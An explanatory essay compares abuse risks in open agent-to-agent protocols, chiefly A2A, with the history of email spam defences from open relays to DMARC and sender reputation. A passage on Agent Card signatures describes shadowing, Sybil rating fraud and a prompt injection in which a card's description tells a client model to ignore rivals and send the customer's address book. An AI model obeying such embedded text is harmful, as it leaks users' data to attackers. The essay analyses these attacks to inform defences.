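# Abuse in open agent-to-agent protocols and the history of email spam

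## Open agent protocols and the comparison with email

Open agent-to-agent protocols are published rules that let AI agents from different organisations find one another, exchange messages and hand over work. An agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or organisation, such as sending messages, using tools or making payments. Google announced one such protocol, an open standard called the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), in April 2025. Its basic design resembles that of email, in which anyone can run a mail server and any server can send mail to any other. Email's openness also let in spam. Mail operators responded with blocklists and filters, and over the same decades a few large providers came to handle most mail. Agent protocols raise the same questions about how to limit abuse if anyone's agent may contact anyone else's, and about who ends up deciding which messages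 get through.

An open protocol is a published set of rules that lets anyone run a participating server or agent without a central operator's permission. In a closed service, such as a closed messaging app, one company runs the servers and issues the accounts, so a user it bans can no longer reach anyone there. Email is open, so no one can ban a user from all of it, but each receiving server can still refuse any message.

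Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026). Version 0.3 came out that July, and in August IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that deals only with agent software (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). More than 150 organisations back the standard, though Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, finds that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

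### One task over A2A

Suppose a travel-planning agent requests a driving route from an outside agent. In A2A's terms, the planner is the client and the routing agent is the server. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a sample entry for such a routing agent.

The client begins by fetching the server's Agent Card, a machine-readable file that describes what the agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The card sits at a fixed path on the agent's own domain, so a client needs only the domain to find it. The sample card names the company behind the routing agent, describes two skills (planning routes around traffic and drawing custom maps) and lists three network addresses in order of preference. The client uses the first address whose transport method it supports.

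Next the client reads which authentication methods the server accepts. A2A allows five kinds, from a secret key to mutual certificates, where each side proves its identity to the other. The sample card specifies OpenID Connect, a system in which one company, here Google, vouches for a user's login at another. The protocol doesn't cover how the client obtains its credentials, but the client must attach them to every request, and the server must check them each time. The field that lists these methods is optional, so an owner can publish an agent that requires no credentials.

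The client can then send a message with one or more parts, each of which holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. In Ghumare's example, "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" is a complete request. The server may answer a quick request with a message, which ends the exchange. For anything longer, it opens a task, a record with an identifier and a current state.

A2A defines nine task states. "Submitted" and "working" mean that the task is under way. "Input required" means that the task is paused because the server needs more information, and "authorization required" means that it is paused because the server needs a credential or a person's approval. In the specification's example of a pause for input, a client asks for a flight without naming any cities, the server asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to, and work resumes once the client answers. While a task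 is open, the client can check its state at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or give the server an address to notify. A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The ninth state, "unspecified", is a placeholder. Rejection is the state that matters for abuse, because it lets the receiving agent decline a request at the outset or drop it later.

The server returns the finished route as an artifact, A2A's name for a task's output. It does not expose its model, memory, tools or plan to the client.

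A2A therefore doesn't specify what the routing agent does while it is "working". That work often uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. Through MCP, the routing agent might query a traffic database, sending inputs in a format that the database's operator has described and getting structured data back. A2A covers the case where the other end is also an agent, with its own owner and some discretion. That agent can ask a question, refuse, or pass part of the job to someone else. The two protocols work together, and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both. Anthropic contributed MCP when the foundation formed in December 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). A stranger's MCP tool can also cause harm, but A2A is more like email because it connects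 two correspondents, each acting for somebody.

### One email

Alice, who works at a small firm with its own mail server, writes to Bob at another company. Her mail program passes the message to her firm's server, which looks up the domain in Bob's address (the part after the @ sign) in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory of names. The domain's mail exchanger (MX) record names the machine that receives its mail.

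Alice's server then connects to that machine using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). It gives its own name, a return address, Bob's address and then the text of the message. At each step the receiving server replies with a numeric code. A code that begins with 2 means acceptance, 4 means the sender should try again later, and 5 means refusal. After accepting the message, the receiving server is responsible for it. The message usually goes to Bob's inbox or junk folder, and Alice has no sure way to find out which.

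Alice needed no account or password at Bob's company to email him, and their companies had no prior arrangement. SMTP on its own also does not check the return address, so a sender can supply a false one. Later authentication standards partly fixed this.

| | Email | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Anyone with a mail server, or an account on one | Any client that meets the authentication rules on the receiving agent's card |
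| How the sender finds the recipient | The MX record of the domain in the address | The Agent Card on the agent's domain, a catalogue of agents, or an address the client already holds |
| How the sender shows its identity | A network address and a return address of its own choosing, plus later domain checks | Credentials with every request, where the card asks for them |
| What the receiver does with a message | Accepts or refuses it, then files it for a person to read | Checks credentials, then replies, opens a task or rejects it, usually with no person reading first |
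| What sending costs | Next to nothing per message | No charge under the protocol; the receiver bears the cost of running a model on the request |

As the first row shows, an A2A server can require credentials from everyone, whereas SMTP was built to accept mail from strangers. How well this requirement prevents spam depends on who issues the credentials. A company that issues them only to firms it has contracts with can deal with abuse through those contracts, but its agent is then much less open than a mailbox. Some current uses are restricted in this way. For instance, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei uses A2A between the assistant built into its phones and the agents inside apps.

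A company that wants business from strangers has to give credentials to almost anyone who signs up, so a valid credential shows little more than that the same account has returned. The company can instead rely on logins from a large provider, as the sample card does with Google. This saves work and makes the provider's rules about who may hold an account part of the agent's defence against abuse. A gatekeeper (a company whose decision to accept or refuse traffic determines whether a sender can reach many recipients) could therefore emerge at the login step, even though the protocol has no central operator.

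### What A2A leaves undefined

A client can fetch an agent's Agent Card if it knows the agent's domain, but a client that only knows it needs a hotel in Lyon has to search for a suitable agent. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* (2025) proposes curated registries, which collect Agent Cards and answer queries about them, but the protocol sets no standard interface for querying one. This gap remained in September 2026, when the second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) listed the missing registry first among the things A2A does not provide.

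Google Cloud has a catalogue of agents in preview, according to its *Agent Registry release notes*. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* summarises a format that a Linux Foundation working group is drafting. A domain would use the format to publish a list of its agents and tools, which any registry could collect. Which approach wins matters because whoever runs a popular catalogue chooses which agents appear in it and in what order. With a shared format, a rival could at least build a catalogue from the same lists.

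A2A also has no reputation system. The Agent Card has fields for an agent's name, provider, skills and security requirements, but none for its past conduct. The protocol's operations let a client send messages and manage tasks, but none lets anyone report a bad agent or look up another's record. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends measures against abuse that each agent takes alone: limiting the rate of requests, logging failed logins, and watching for odd patterns such as a burst of new tasks. These are sensible measures against a flood from one source, but if a company cuts off a client for flooding its agent, A2A gives other companies no way to find out.

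A2A only partly specifies permissions. When a server pauses a task to ask for authorization, the request can pass back through a chain of agents to a person who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY has a stake in this gap because it develops an identity system meant to fill it, though it also describes this limit on A2A's scope as deliberate. Engineers at the data company Eon ran into a related problem when they put A2A into use. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026) that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person making the request, so a receiver may know which program is calling but not on whose behalf.

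SMTP also left most of this out. It has no directory of people and no record of who behaves badly, so mail operators had to add their own.

### What a signature on an Agent Card proves

Version 1.0, released in March 2026, specified exactly how to sign an Agent Card, though signing remains optional. The signature field had existed since version 0.3, as Ghumare notes. To sign a card, its owner removes the signature field, puts the rest into a standard form so that copies with different spacing produce identical bytes, and signs the result with a private key. A client repeats the formatting and checks the signature against the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the card's contents after signing.

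How well a signature protects the client depends on where the client gets the public key. It can use a key it already trusts or download one from an address supplied with the signature. Ghumare relays the security company Palo Alto Networks' description of an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address for requests. A client that already holds the real owner's key will detect the copy, but one that downloads whatever key the card points to may not, because the attacker can sign the copy with their own key.

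The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare is rightly more careful, noting that after checking the signature, a client must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. A signature shows who wrote a card, but a swindler can also sign a card correctly. In email, senders caused the trouble, and a client that only sends requests needs no card. Cards belong to servers, the agents that receive requests, so signing them helps a client avoid a fake server but gives a server no information about an unwanted client.

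A valid signature does not prevent a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to gain influence or escape a bad record. Suppose a catalogue ranks agents by ratings from other agents. The owner of a poor hotel-booking agent could register two hundred domains, set up an agent on each and have them all praise the booking agent. All two hundred agents' cards can carry valid signatures. If complaints still pile up, the owner can drop the booking agent's name and come back under a new one.

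Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An attacker can put this text in an agent's card, because a client's model often reads the card when choosing whom to hire. For example, a client looking for a translator might read a card whose description ends with an order to ignore all other candidates and include the customer's address book in the first message. The model receives that order together with its owner's real instructions and may follow it. A fraudulent email generally has to persuade a person to act, whereas the agent that reads this card may already have access to the address book and the means to send it. The card's signature would still be valid, because whoever wrote the description also signed it.

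## How email moved from open relays to sender reputation

SMTP began with fewer protections than A2A has now. A receiving server asked for no credentials and accepted any sender name it was given. Mail operators added defences over about thirty years, mostly after spammers had got around the previous one.

### Open relays

An open relay is a mail server that forwards mail from any sender to any recipient. In the 1980s, running one was a common courtesy. Many machines were online only part of the time or could not reach every destination, so a better-connected server would take a stranger's message and pass it on. The people who ran these servers formed a small community. Eric Allman recalls in ACM Queue's *E-mail Authentication what, why how?* (2006) that they could deal with offenders by shunning them.

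Shunning stopped working as the network grew. Allman, who wrote the mail server sendmail, puts the number of internet hosts at under 100,000 in 1989 and nearly 40 million by early 1998. Dave Crocker, an email engineer, compares this growth to a small town turning into a city where most people are strangers. He thinks the original design suited the small early network, and that spam was a predictable result of the internet's success.

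Open relays were useful to spammers because SMTP lets a sender address one message to many recipients. A spammer on a slow line could connect to a company's server, send it one copy of an advertisement with several thousand addresses, and disconnect. The server then made several thousand deliveries at the company's expense, and the company looked like the source to the recipients' servers. Administrators learned of the abuse from their connection bills and from strangers' angry complaints.

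Administrators could close an open relay by changing its settings. Alice's server, from the earlier example, should accept mail from Alice to anyone and from anyone to Alice, and refuse mail between strangers. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, published anti-spam recommendations for mail servers as *RFC 2505*. Nobody could order administrators to follow them, but other administrators applied pressure by beginning to refuse mail from relays that stayed open, which required knowing which relays those were.

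### Blocklists

A blocklist is a shared list of addresses or domains from which servers refuse mail. The first blocklists listed open relays. According to *The Death of Decentralization in SMTP* (2022), administrators put their lists into their own domain name servers, where anyone could query them. This was convenient because every mail server already queried domain name servers.

Suppose Alice's server, at the network address 192.0.2.25, connects to Bob's. Bob's server reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's domain and looks up the result:

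`25.2.0.192.blocklist.example`

If the blocklist includes Alice's server, the reply is a dummy address such as `127.0.0.2`, which just means "listed". Otherwise the reply is that no such name exists. The numbers in the query are reversed because domain names go from the specific to the general, so reversing them keeps neighbouring addresses together. The check takes one small query, and Bob's server can refuse the connection before receiving any of the message. Banday and Qadri (2006), in *SPAM*, count this as a main advantage of blocklists, along with low processor load.

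Being put on a blocklist also cost a spammer money, while rewording a message cost nothing. Hearn (2014), a former member of Gmail's abuse team, points out in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* that blocklists used up something the spammer had paid for.

A wrong listing hurt other people too. Administrators argued about whether it was acceptable to probe someone else's server to see if it relayed, and about what its owner should have to do to get off a list after fixing it. Each list had its own rules. Many bulk mailers did not think they were spamming, but a list's operator could disagree and cut them off from every server that used the list. Hearn calls the operators "judge, jury and executioner". The operators of one early list, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), were so sure of their right to publish it that they put up a page explaining how to sue them.

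Some blocked senders had sent no spam. Singaraju and Kang (2007) note in *RepuScore* that several organisations can share one network address, so a spammer at one damages the reputation of all. Such errors were slow to correct because the sender bore the loss, while the receiver, who could have overridden the list, often never knew that mail was missing.

Blocklists also missed a great deal. Singaraju and Kang cite a study in which two or more lists together identified only 50% of spam.

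### Content filters

Servers then filtered the mail that got past the blocklists by its contents. The crudest filters looked for fixed patterns of letters. Hearn describes one such rule at Gmail that threw away the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina, whose name contains "viagra" when written without the space.

Statistical filters were more forgiving because no single word determined whether a message was blocked. Such a filter counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known good mail. If "refinance" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of good mail, finding it multiplies the odds of spam by 50. The filter combines the ratios for all the words, so a banker's email about refinancing can still get through if its other words are typical of good mail. The first release of Gmail used SpamAssassin, a free program that adds up the results of many tests. Google soon found it inadequate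 and built its own filter.

Spammers responded by misspelling the words that marked a message as spam or padding the message with harmless ones, and some put the advertisement inside a picture. A filter can convert pictures to text, but *The War Against Spam*, a description of Google's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, lists this among the steps that need a lot of computing power when run on millions of messages a day. Google's filters also had to work in every language, including some in which a program cannot easily tell where a word ends.

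A server must also accept a message before it can read it, which was tolerable while spam was a small part of the mail. Judge and Alperovitch reported in *Mapping the email universe* that spam went from 10–20% of internet mail to 80–90% in about three years. They argued that at that level it made more sense to identify the senders of wanted mail first.

### Infected home computers

Much of this spam came from botnets, networks of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely. Many of these computers were home machines whose owners didn't know they were infected. A botnet could send a thousand messages to Bob's company from a thousand different addresses, most of which blocklist operators had never seen.

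Blocklist operators responded by listing addresses that had not yet sent any spam. Spamhaus, the best-known of them, keeps a "policy block list" of the address ranges that internet providers assign to homes, on the theory that nobody should be running a mail server there. The list stops a newly infected computer at its first message, but it also stops hobbyists who run mail servers at home, who have to send through their internet provider's server instead.

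Some internet providers went further and blocked port 25, the channel that mail servers use to reach one another, on home connections. In the exchange in CircleID's *port 25 blocking or fix smtp and leave port 25 alone*, one side objected that customers would resent the blocking and that it would never be universal. The other answered that providers would have a worse problem if they let infected machines keep sending spam.

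Greylisting took fewer resources and exploited the way bots send mail. When an unfamiliar machine connects, the server replies with a temporary refusal, a code beginning with 4 that means the sender should try again later. A properly run mail server retries, typically within half an hour, but a bot working through millions of addresses usually moves on. Greylisting also delays the first message from any new correspondent.

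All this worked well against bots. Hearn says that botnets sent enormous volumes of spam, but that it was the easiest kind to filter and took up very little of his time at Gmail. However, a machine with a clean record could still send mail under anybody's name.

### One genuine and one forged message

Sender authentication is a check that a message comes from the domain it names. SMTP had no such check, according to Allman, because it is older than the Domain Name System and there was nowhere to publish who could send mail for a domain. By the time there was such a place, hundreds of millions of mail programs and servers were in use, and some servers still lacked an upgrade from 1993. So any check had to be an optional addition, and receivers had to keep accepting mail without it for years.

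Email now uses three such checks together. Suppose Alice's firm owns the domain harbour.example, and she sends Bob an invoice. A scammer also sends Bob an invoice in Alice's name, with different bank details. Each message has a return address, which the sending server gives during the SMTP exchange, and a From address, which Bob sees. SMTP does not require the two addresses to match.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the return address. Alice's firm publishes a record in the Domain Name System:

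`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.16/28 -all`

This record authorises a block of 16 network addresses to send the domain's mail, and its ending is the owner's request that receivers reject mail from anywhere else. Alice's server is in the block, so her message passes. If the swindler gives a return address at harbour.example, the forgery fails SPF. A cleverer swindler buys the domain parcel.example that morning, gives it an SPF record that authorises the swindler's own machine, and uses a return address there. The forgery then passes SPF, and Bob still sees Alice's name because SPF doesn't check the From line.

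With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), Alice's server computes a short digest of the message's text and main headers, signs it with a private key, and attaches the signature and the domain it signs for. Bob's server fetches the public key from that domain's records and uses it to check the signature against the message. The swindler cannot sign for harbour.example without its private key, but can still sign correctly for parcel.example.

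Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap. A message passes DMARC only if SPF or DKIM has succeeded for the domain in the From line, which is the one Bob sees.

| | Alice's message | The forgery |
|---|---|---|
| From line | harbour.example | harbour.example |
| SPF | Passes for harbour.example | Passes for parcel.example |
| DKIM | Passes for harbour.example | Passes for parcel.example |
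| DMARC | Passes | Fails, because neither result matches the From line |

When a message fails, Bob's server looks up the DMARC record of harbour.example, in which the owner asks receivers to do nothing ("none"), treat the message as suspicious ("quarantine"), or refuse it ("reject"). The owner can also ask for reports on mail that uses the domain. Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the owner's request is a preference that the receiver can take into account.

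Together, the three checks stop the swindler from using Alice's exact domain, but the swindler can still register harbour-billing.example and send messages from it that pass all three.

### Forwarding and mailing lists

Some legitimate mail fails these checks. Suppose Bob gives out an address at his old university, which forwards everything to his current mailbox. Alice's message now reaches Bob's server from the university's machine, which is not in her firm's SPF record, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature is still valid if the university hasn't changed the message, and DMARC needs only one of the two checks to match. If Alice's firm never set up DKIM, her message fails DMARC too.

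Mailing lists cause a worse problem. When Alice writes to a list, its server adds an unsubscribe footer and sends the message to every member. The footer changes the text, so her signature no longer verifies. The list usually substitutes its own return address too, so SPF passes for the list's domain while the From line still shows Alice's. Neither check then passes for Alice's domain, and if her firm has asked other servers to reject such mail, members' servers may refuse her message. The list can avoid this by putting its own address in the From line, but that makes it harder to see who wrote each message.

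A mistake in an SPF record can also authorise too many senders. Word to the Wise, an email consultancy, describes a client who meant to authorise a block of eight IP addresses but typed "/8" instead of "/29". This authorised 16,777,216 addresses, including some that spammers were using. Their spam passed SPF as the client's own, and the client's real mail began going to junk folders.

### What a pass reveals

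John Levine, in *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, illustrated the main difficulty with authentication using the example of a message fully authenticated as coming from flurble.net. A recipient who has never heard of flurble.net still doesn't know what to do with the message.

The inventors of these checks knew that spammers had good reason to authenticate their mail. *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, a guide by SPF's author, Wong, has a chapter of advice for spammers, which includes publishing SPF records, buying domains and reusing expired ones. Mori, Takahashi and colleagues (2011) later reported in *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* that 37% of about 66,000 domains that Spamhaus had found in spam published SPF records, compared with 58% of 500 prominent websites. Some of the spammers' records authorised the entire IPv4 address space,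 so mail from an infected computer almost anywhere would pass an SPF check.

Figures from Gmail make it possible to work out how much a pass was worth. Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described how Google's service judged the domains that wrote to it. According to a summary of that paper by Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, Gmail could authenticate about 40% of spam and could not authenticate 26% of good mail. Assume that half of all mail is spam. Then 1,000 messages divide as follows:

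| | Spam | Good mail | Share that is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated | 200 | 370 | 35% |
| Not authenticated | 300 | 130 | 70% |

Before the authentication check, a message has a 50% chance of being spam. A pass lowers that to 35%, and anything other than a pass raises it to 70%. Neither result is close to reliable enough to act on alone. Accepting every message that passes would let in 200 of the 500 spam messages, and refusing every message that doesn't would block 130 of the 500 good ones.

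The assumption that half of all mail was spam is also low for the time. In 2006, AOL and Microsoft said 90–95% of the mail they received was spam, according to ClickZ's *The Tide Is Turning for Authentication*. If 90% of mail were spam, the same rates would make 83% of authenticated mail spam.

Authentication could still be useful even when spammers adopted it. eWeek argued that spammers who published SPF records were "playing right into our hands", because a receiver can hold a verified name's past behavior against it. That seems right, but it works only if somebody keeps a record of that behavior.

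### Gmail's reputation score

A sender's reputation is a score computed from the verdicts on its past messages. Gmail scored domains because, as Hearn explains, they are more stable than network addresses and harder for a spammer to obtain. In 2006 many domains published no SPF record, so Gmail also made a "best guess" about whether the sending machine belonged to the domain.

The score had two inputs: how Gmail's own filter had classified the domain's earlier mail, and how often users had clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". In its simplest form the formula is a percentage:

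reputation = 100 × good messages ÷ all messages

Suppose a domain sends 10,000 messages, and the filter puts 9,500 in inboxes and 500 in junk folders. Users then report 300 of the inbox messages as spam and rescue 100 from junk. If each click only corrects the filter's verdict on that message, 9,300 messages count as good and the domain scores 93. Hearn says that in practice a click counted for much more than an automatic verdict.

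According to Metro, mail from domains that scored below about 5 went to the junk folder, mail from domains that scored above about 80 went to the inbox, and a statistical filter classified the rest. Most domains scored near one end or the other, so the filter had much less mail to classify. A user's own rating of a sender overrode the general score for that user.

The method also worked on a much smaller scale than Gmail's, according to the operator of box67, a mail service for a few friends and family. In a reply in *A Zero Spam Mail System* (2019), a discussion among email engineers, the operator reported the same wide gap between good and bad domains and said box67 could pass 90% of its good mail on reputation alone. The operator still gave up and moved to Gmail, partly because Gmail's filtering looked better.

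Speed turned out to matter a great deal. Hearn describes the score as a moving average, which Singaraju and Kang write in a form like this:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × score for the latest period

The constant α sets how much the past counts. If a domain with a score of 95 begins to send nothing but spam, its score takes 28 periods to fall below 5 when α is 0.9, but only five when α is 0.5. A low α also heavily penalizes an honest firm with one infected computer, since a single period of pure spam would cut its score from 95 to 47.5 if α is 0.5. Shortening the periods helps with both problems. The first version of Gmail's system recalculated scores in batches that took hours to catch up, and spammers rushed to finish sending before the scores changed, so Google replaced it with a version that updated continuously.

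Google also began to score other features of a message, especially its links, because spammers need working links to bring readers to a shop. When Gmail blocked the known links, spammers bought random domains in bulk under cheap top-level domains. When registrars cracked down on those, spammers put their pages on free blog hosts and behind link shorteners. A bad score for one feature could also spread to others. If a known bad link turned up in mail from an unknown machine, the machine got a bad score too, so a spammer who forgot to change one detail could end up with bad scores for all the others.

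User reports were incomplete because many people never clicked either button. Taylor and colleagues worried that if fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, the unreported copies could enter the filter's training data as good mail. Still, the design lasted. Brandon Long, a Gmail engineer, wrote in the same discussion in 2019 that it had become faster and larger and used some machine learning, but that Taylor would still recognise it.

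Hearn credits it with ending the political fights over blocklists, because Gmail's users now defined spam by what they reported. But a sender whose mail is blocked or marked as spam may still have nobody to complain to. Sean Kamath, who runs two small mail servers for family, wrote in a comment under Berezin (2026), *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, that Google usually marks his mail as spam and that Hotmail claims his server is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that Hotmail's message almost always refers to Microsoft's internal list, and that requests for removal sometimes get no reply or a canned one.

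### Spam from good addresses

Once filters favoured domains with a good record, spammers began using accounts on those domains. Mail from a free Gmail or Hotmail account was authenticated and benefited from the domain's excellent reputation, and no receiver could block the whole domain without losing a lot of wanted mail. Taylor and colleagues attribute the move to the growing use of SPF and DKIM. Gmail was especially attractive because it left the user's network address out of the message, which protected privacy but also meant other companies' filters couldn't use the address to judge the message.

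The free providers now had to judge people who wanted to send mail, and they had less evidence to use, because a provider often never learns whether the recipient of an outgoing message considered it spam. They asked new users to read distorted letters that software could not read. Spammers passed the images to people who were paid to solve them, or who thought they were solving them to get into another website.

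Hearn says that much of Gmail's anti-spam work between 2006 and 2010 went into filtering sign-ups. The price of ready-made Gmail accounts on a Russian website rose from about $25 per thousand to roughly four times that, which was one sign of success. Pushing the price higher was hard because Gmail let suspicious applicants verify themselves with a phone number, and at that price it was profitable for spammers to buy SIM cards in bulk.

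From about 2010, some spammers switched to stealing accounts. They used passwords leaked from other websites to get into real people's mailboxes, then wrote to everyone in the address book. Simpson, writing on the email company MailChannels' blog, saw this as a general weakness of authentication and reputation, because the better they work, the more valuable it is to hijack an honest sender. Google spent about two and a half years on the problem and declared victory in early 2013.

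Spam from free accounts continues, but limits on each account keep the volume small. Levine (2025), in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al*, reports still getting sales pitches from throwaway accounts at large providers, which probably send no more than about 1,000 messages at a time.

### The bulk-sender rules

Meanwhile, honest senders had adopted authentication. In December 2013, 91.4% of good mail to Gmail came from authenticated senders, according to Google figures relayed on the forum WebmasterWorld by one of its administrators, engine (2013). Refusing all other mail would then have blocked about 9% of Gmail's good mail, compared with 26% in 2006. As that share fell, it became realistic to require authentication for delivery.

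Google and Yahoo imposed new requirements on large senders in 2024. Google checks every sender's SPF, DKIM, encryption and spam rate. According to Twilio, which sells email-sending services, a sender of more than 5,000 messages a day must also publish a DMARC record and let recipients unsubscribe with one click. Complaints must stay below 0.3% of messages. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*, the start date was February, but the companies delayed enforcement after firms that send mail for others explained how hard the deadlines were to meet.

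The 0.3% limit is stricter than it looks. Suped's *How does Gmail's new spam rate calculation impact email list management* (2025), a guide from a company that sells email tools, says that Gmail bases the complaint rate only on signed messages that reached the inboxes of "engaged" recipients. If a shop sends 10,000 messages, 6,000 of them meet that description, and 24 people complain, then Gmail records a rate of 0.4%, which is over the limit, even though only 0.24% of the messages sent drew complaints.

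Large providers have since tightened their rules. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for bulk mail to its consumer addresses in May 2025. That August, Word to the Wise noted sporadic rejections of mail whose Message-ID, the label that identifies each message, did not follow the required format.

DMARC became more official in May 2026, when the IETF published a revised version as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. The revision drops a setting that let domain owners apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail. It doesn't require domains to ask receivers to reject failing mail, or receivers to comply if asked.

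The 2024 rules require a DMARC record but accept a policy of "none", with which a domain's owner asks receivers to do nothing about failing mail. In Berezin's count for July 2026, 458,467 domains on a list of the million most popular had DMARC records. Only 46.9% of those domains enforced DMARC, meaning that their owners asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contains only the version number and a policy of "none". It doesn't include a request for reports, so the owner learns nothing about who is using the domain's name.

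Berezin thinks these are starter records that people copied to satisfy a checklist, which is hard to dispute for the bare ones. But some owners have a reason to hesitate. Kamath considered asking for quarantine but held back for fear of making an already poor delivery record worse. Berezin thought quarantine was less risky than that and would mainly harm mailing-list traffic. Until they change their records, the owners of roughly 243,000 popular domains are letting the receiver's own filters decide what happens to at least some forged mail.

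## Three views of where agent protocols are heading

Anyone can still run a mail server, but the company receiving its mail decides, through its filters, whether anybody sees it. There are three views on whether agent protocols will end up in the same position. The abuse view is that junk and fraud will end open access to agents, as they did in email. The interests view is that the companies that write the rules and run the platforms will decide how open agents are, however bad the abuse gets. The design view is that engineers can build an open network that withstands abuse if they include the right protections early. Most of the writers behind these views aren't answering one another, and some weren't writing about agents at all, so a lot of their disagreement is in their assumptions.

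### Abuse will end open access

In August 2026 Jack Haverty asked a mailing list on internet history why a plan from the 1970s had never worked out. ARPA, the US defence agency that funded the early internet, had wanted networked computers to help people communicate, using standards that would eventually fit together. Instead, people got mailboxes, chat rooms and messaging apps that mostly don't connect. Haverty wondered whether the work was unfinished. Brian Carpenter (2026), in *deterioration of email*, replied that the work was starting now, in the form of agentic AI. He added that anyone who thought email had led to large problems with trust, identity and garbage "ain't seen nothing yet".

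Carpenter, a veteran internet engineer, was predicting more abuse. He didn't say that it would end open access.

Seth Godin, who writes about marketing, argues in *An end to fully open networks* (2026) that friction used to protect people from strangers. A stamp cost money, and a phone call required an account and a person to dial. Email removed that friction, so spammers can send messages for free while every recipient bears a small burden. Godin thinks this imbalance killed Usenet, an early discussion network, because nobody had a reason to clean it up at scale. Email survived because people found it useful enough to put up with some junk, and because most early spam wasn't profitable. He expects AI, cloud computing and cheap internet calling to produce more abuse than people will tolerate, and considers it obvious that "open networks can't survive".

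His remedy is a cost for the sender plus an identity layer, so that scammers can't be fully anonymous. He says this might come from an open protocol or a single monopolist, and that he has no idea what the result will look like. So Godin predicts the end of free, anonymous contact, but not necessarily the end of open protocols. He is writing about calls, texts and email, but his point about costs applies at least as well to A2A, where the receiver runs a model on each request. If a hotel's booking agent spends two cents on computing for every message, a sender of 50,000 junk requests a day costs the hotel $1,000 a day, even if the agent is never fooled.

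Unlike Carpenter and Godin, Lopp explains in *The Death of Decentralized Email* how abuse would leave a few companies in charge. Lopp spent a decade at Bronto Software, an email marketing company whose output grew from a few hundred thousand messages a day to over 100 million. Bronto eventually had to hire "deliverability specialists", who were not engineers, to stay on good terms with internet providers and blocklist operators.

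In Lopp's account, the important decision was to judge senders by reputation instead of making them pay. Receivers then had to sort a growing volume of mail. Nobody ran a decentralised reputation service, so the work went to specialists, and in time only the largest businesses could afford to do it themselves. Lopp says five companies now have over 90% of email users. He sees no conspiracy in this. Administrators kept choosing filters because they could install one on a single server and benefit that day, whereas a charge on sending needed almost everyone to switch together.

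Lopp wrote this as a warning to Bitcoin users. He argues that when taking part directly becomes too burdensome, people hand the job to third parties, who can then dictate the rules without formally changing the protocol. The owner of an A2A agent would face the same choice if screening strangers became specialist work. In his history, though, spam centralised email only in combination with a particular remedy, so people can still argue that a different remedy would have worked.

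### Rule-makers and commercial interests will decide

In 2019 Google announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser. Ad blockers had been able to inspect each request a web page made and cancel it. The new rules required them to give Chrome a list of filters in advance, and Google capped the list's length. Google said it made the change for security and speed, and it didn't ban any ad blockers. The blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, which kept the old interface, but people who want all of its features now have to leave Chrome.

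In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) use this case to introduce a pattern they call depoliticization. Companies and industry bodies decide whose interests a piece of software serves through an interface, a default or a standard. The decision then looks like a technical matter, and outsiders struggle to challenge it. They trace the pattern through ad blockers, recommendation feeds, automated financial advisers and spam filters. They find that email inboxes improved while the organised ability to contest filtering collapsed, but they leave open whether the improvement required the loss.

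Of the cases considered, recommendation feeds are the hardest for the abuse view to explain. Platforms controlled the data, servers and goals of those feeds from launch. Junk could not have driven users away from an open alternative, because no open alternative had existed.

Gamba and colleagues think agents are following the same path. They look mainly at MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts A2A. Anyone can propose a change to MCP and read notes of the maintainers' meetings. But the foundation's governing board, which controls its budget and membership criteria, is made up of large members such as Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. User groups have no formal standing, and a person harmed by a decision has no procedure for contesting it. Volunteers ran the main ad-blocking list for five years, and the shared email blocklists for eight, before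 industry bodies became important. But MCP already had an industry board within about two years of its release.

Gamba and colleagues also say that membership tier decides which proposed changes succeed. Their evidence for this is weaker, since controlling the budget doesn't mean controlling the specification, and they give no example of the board overruling the maintainers. They think users and the public can still change the outcome, and propose giving both a formal role.

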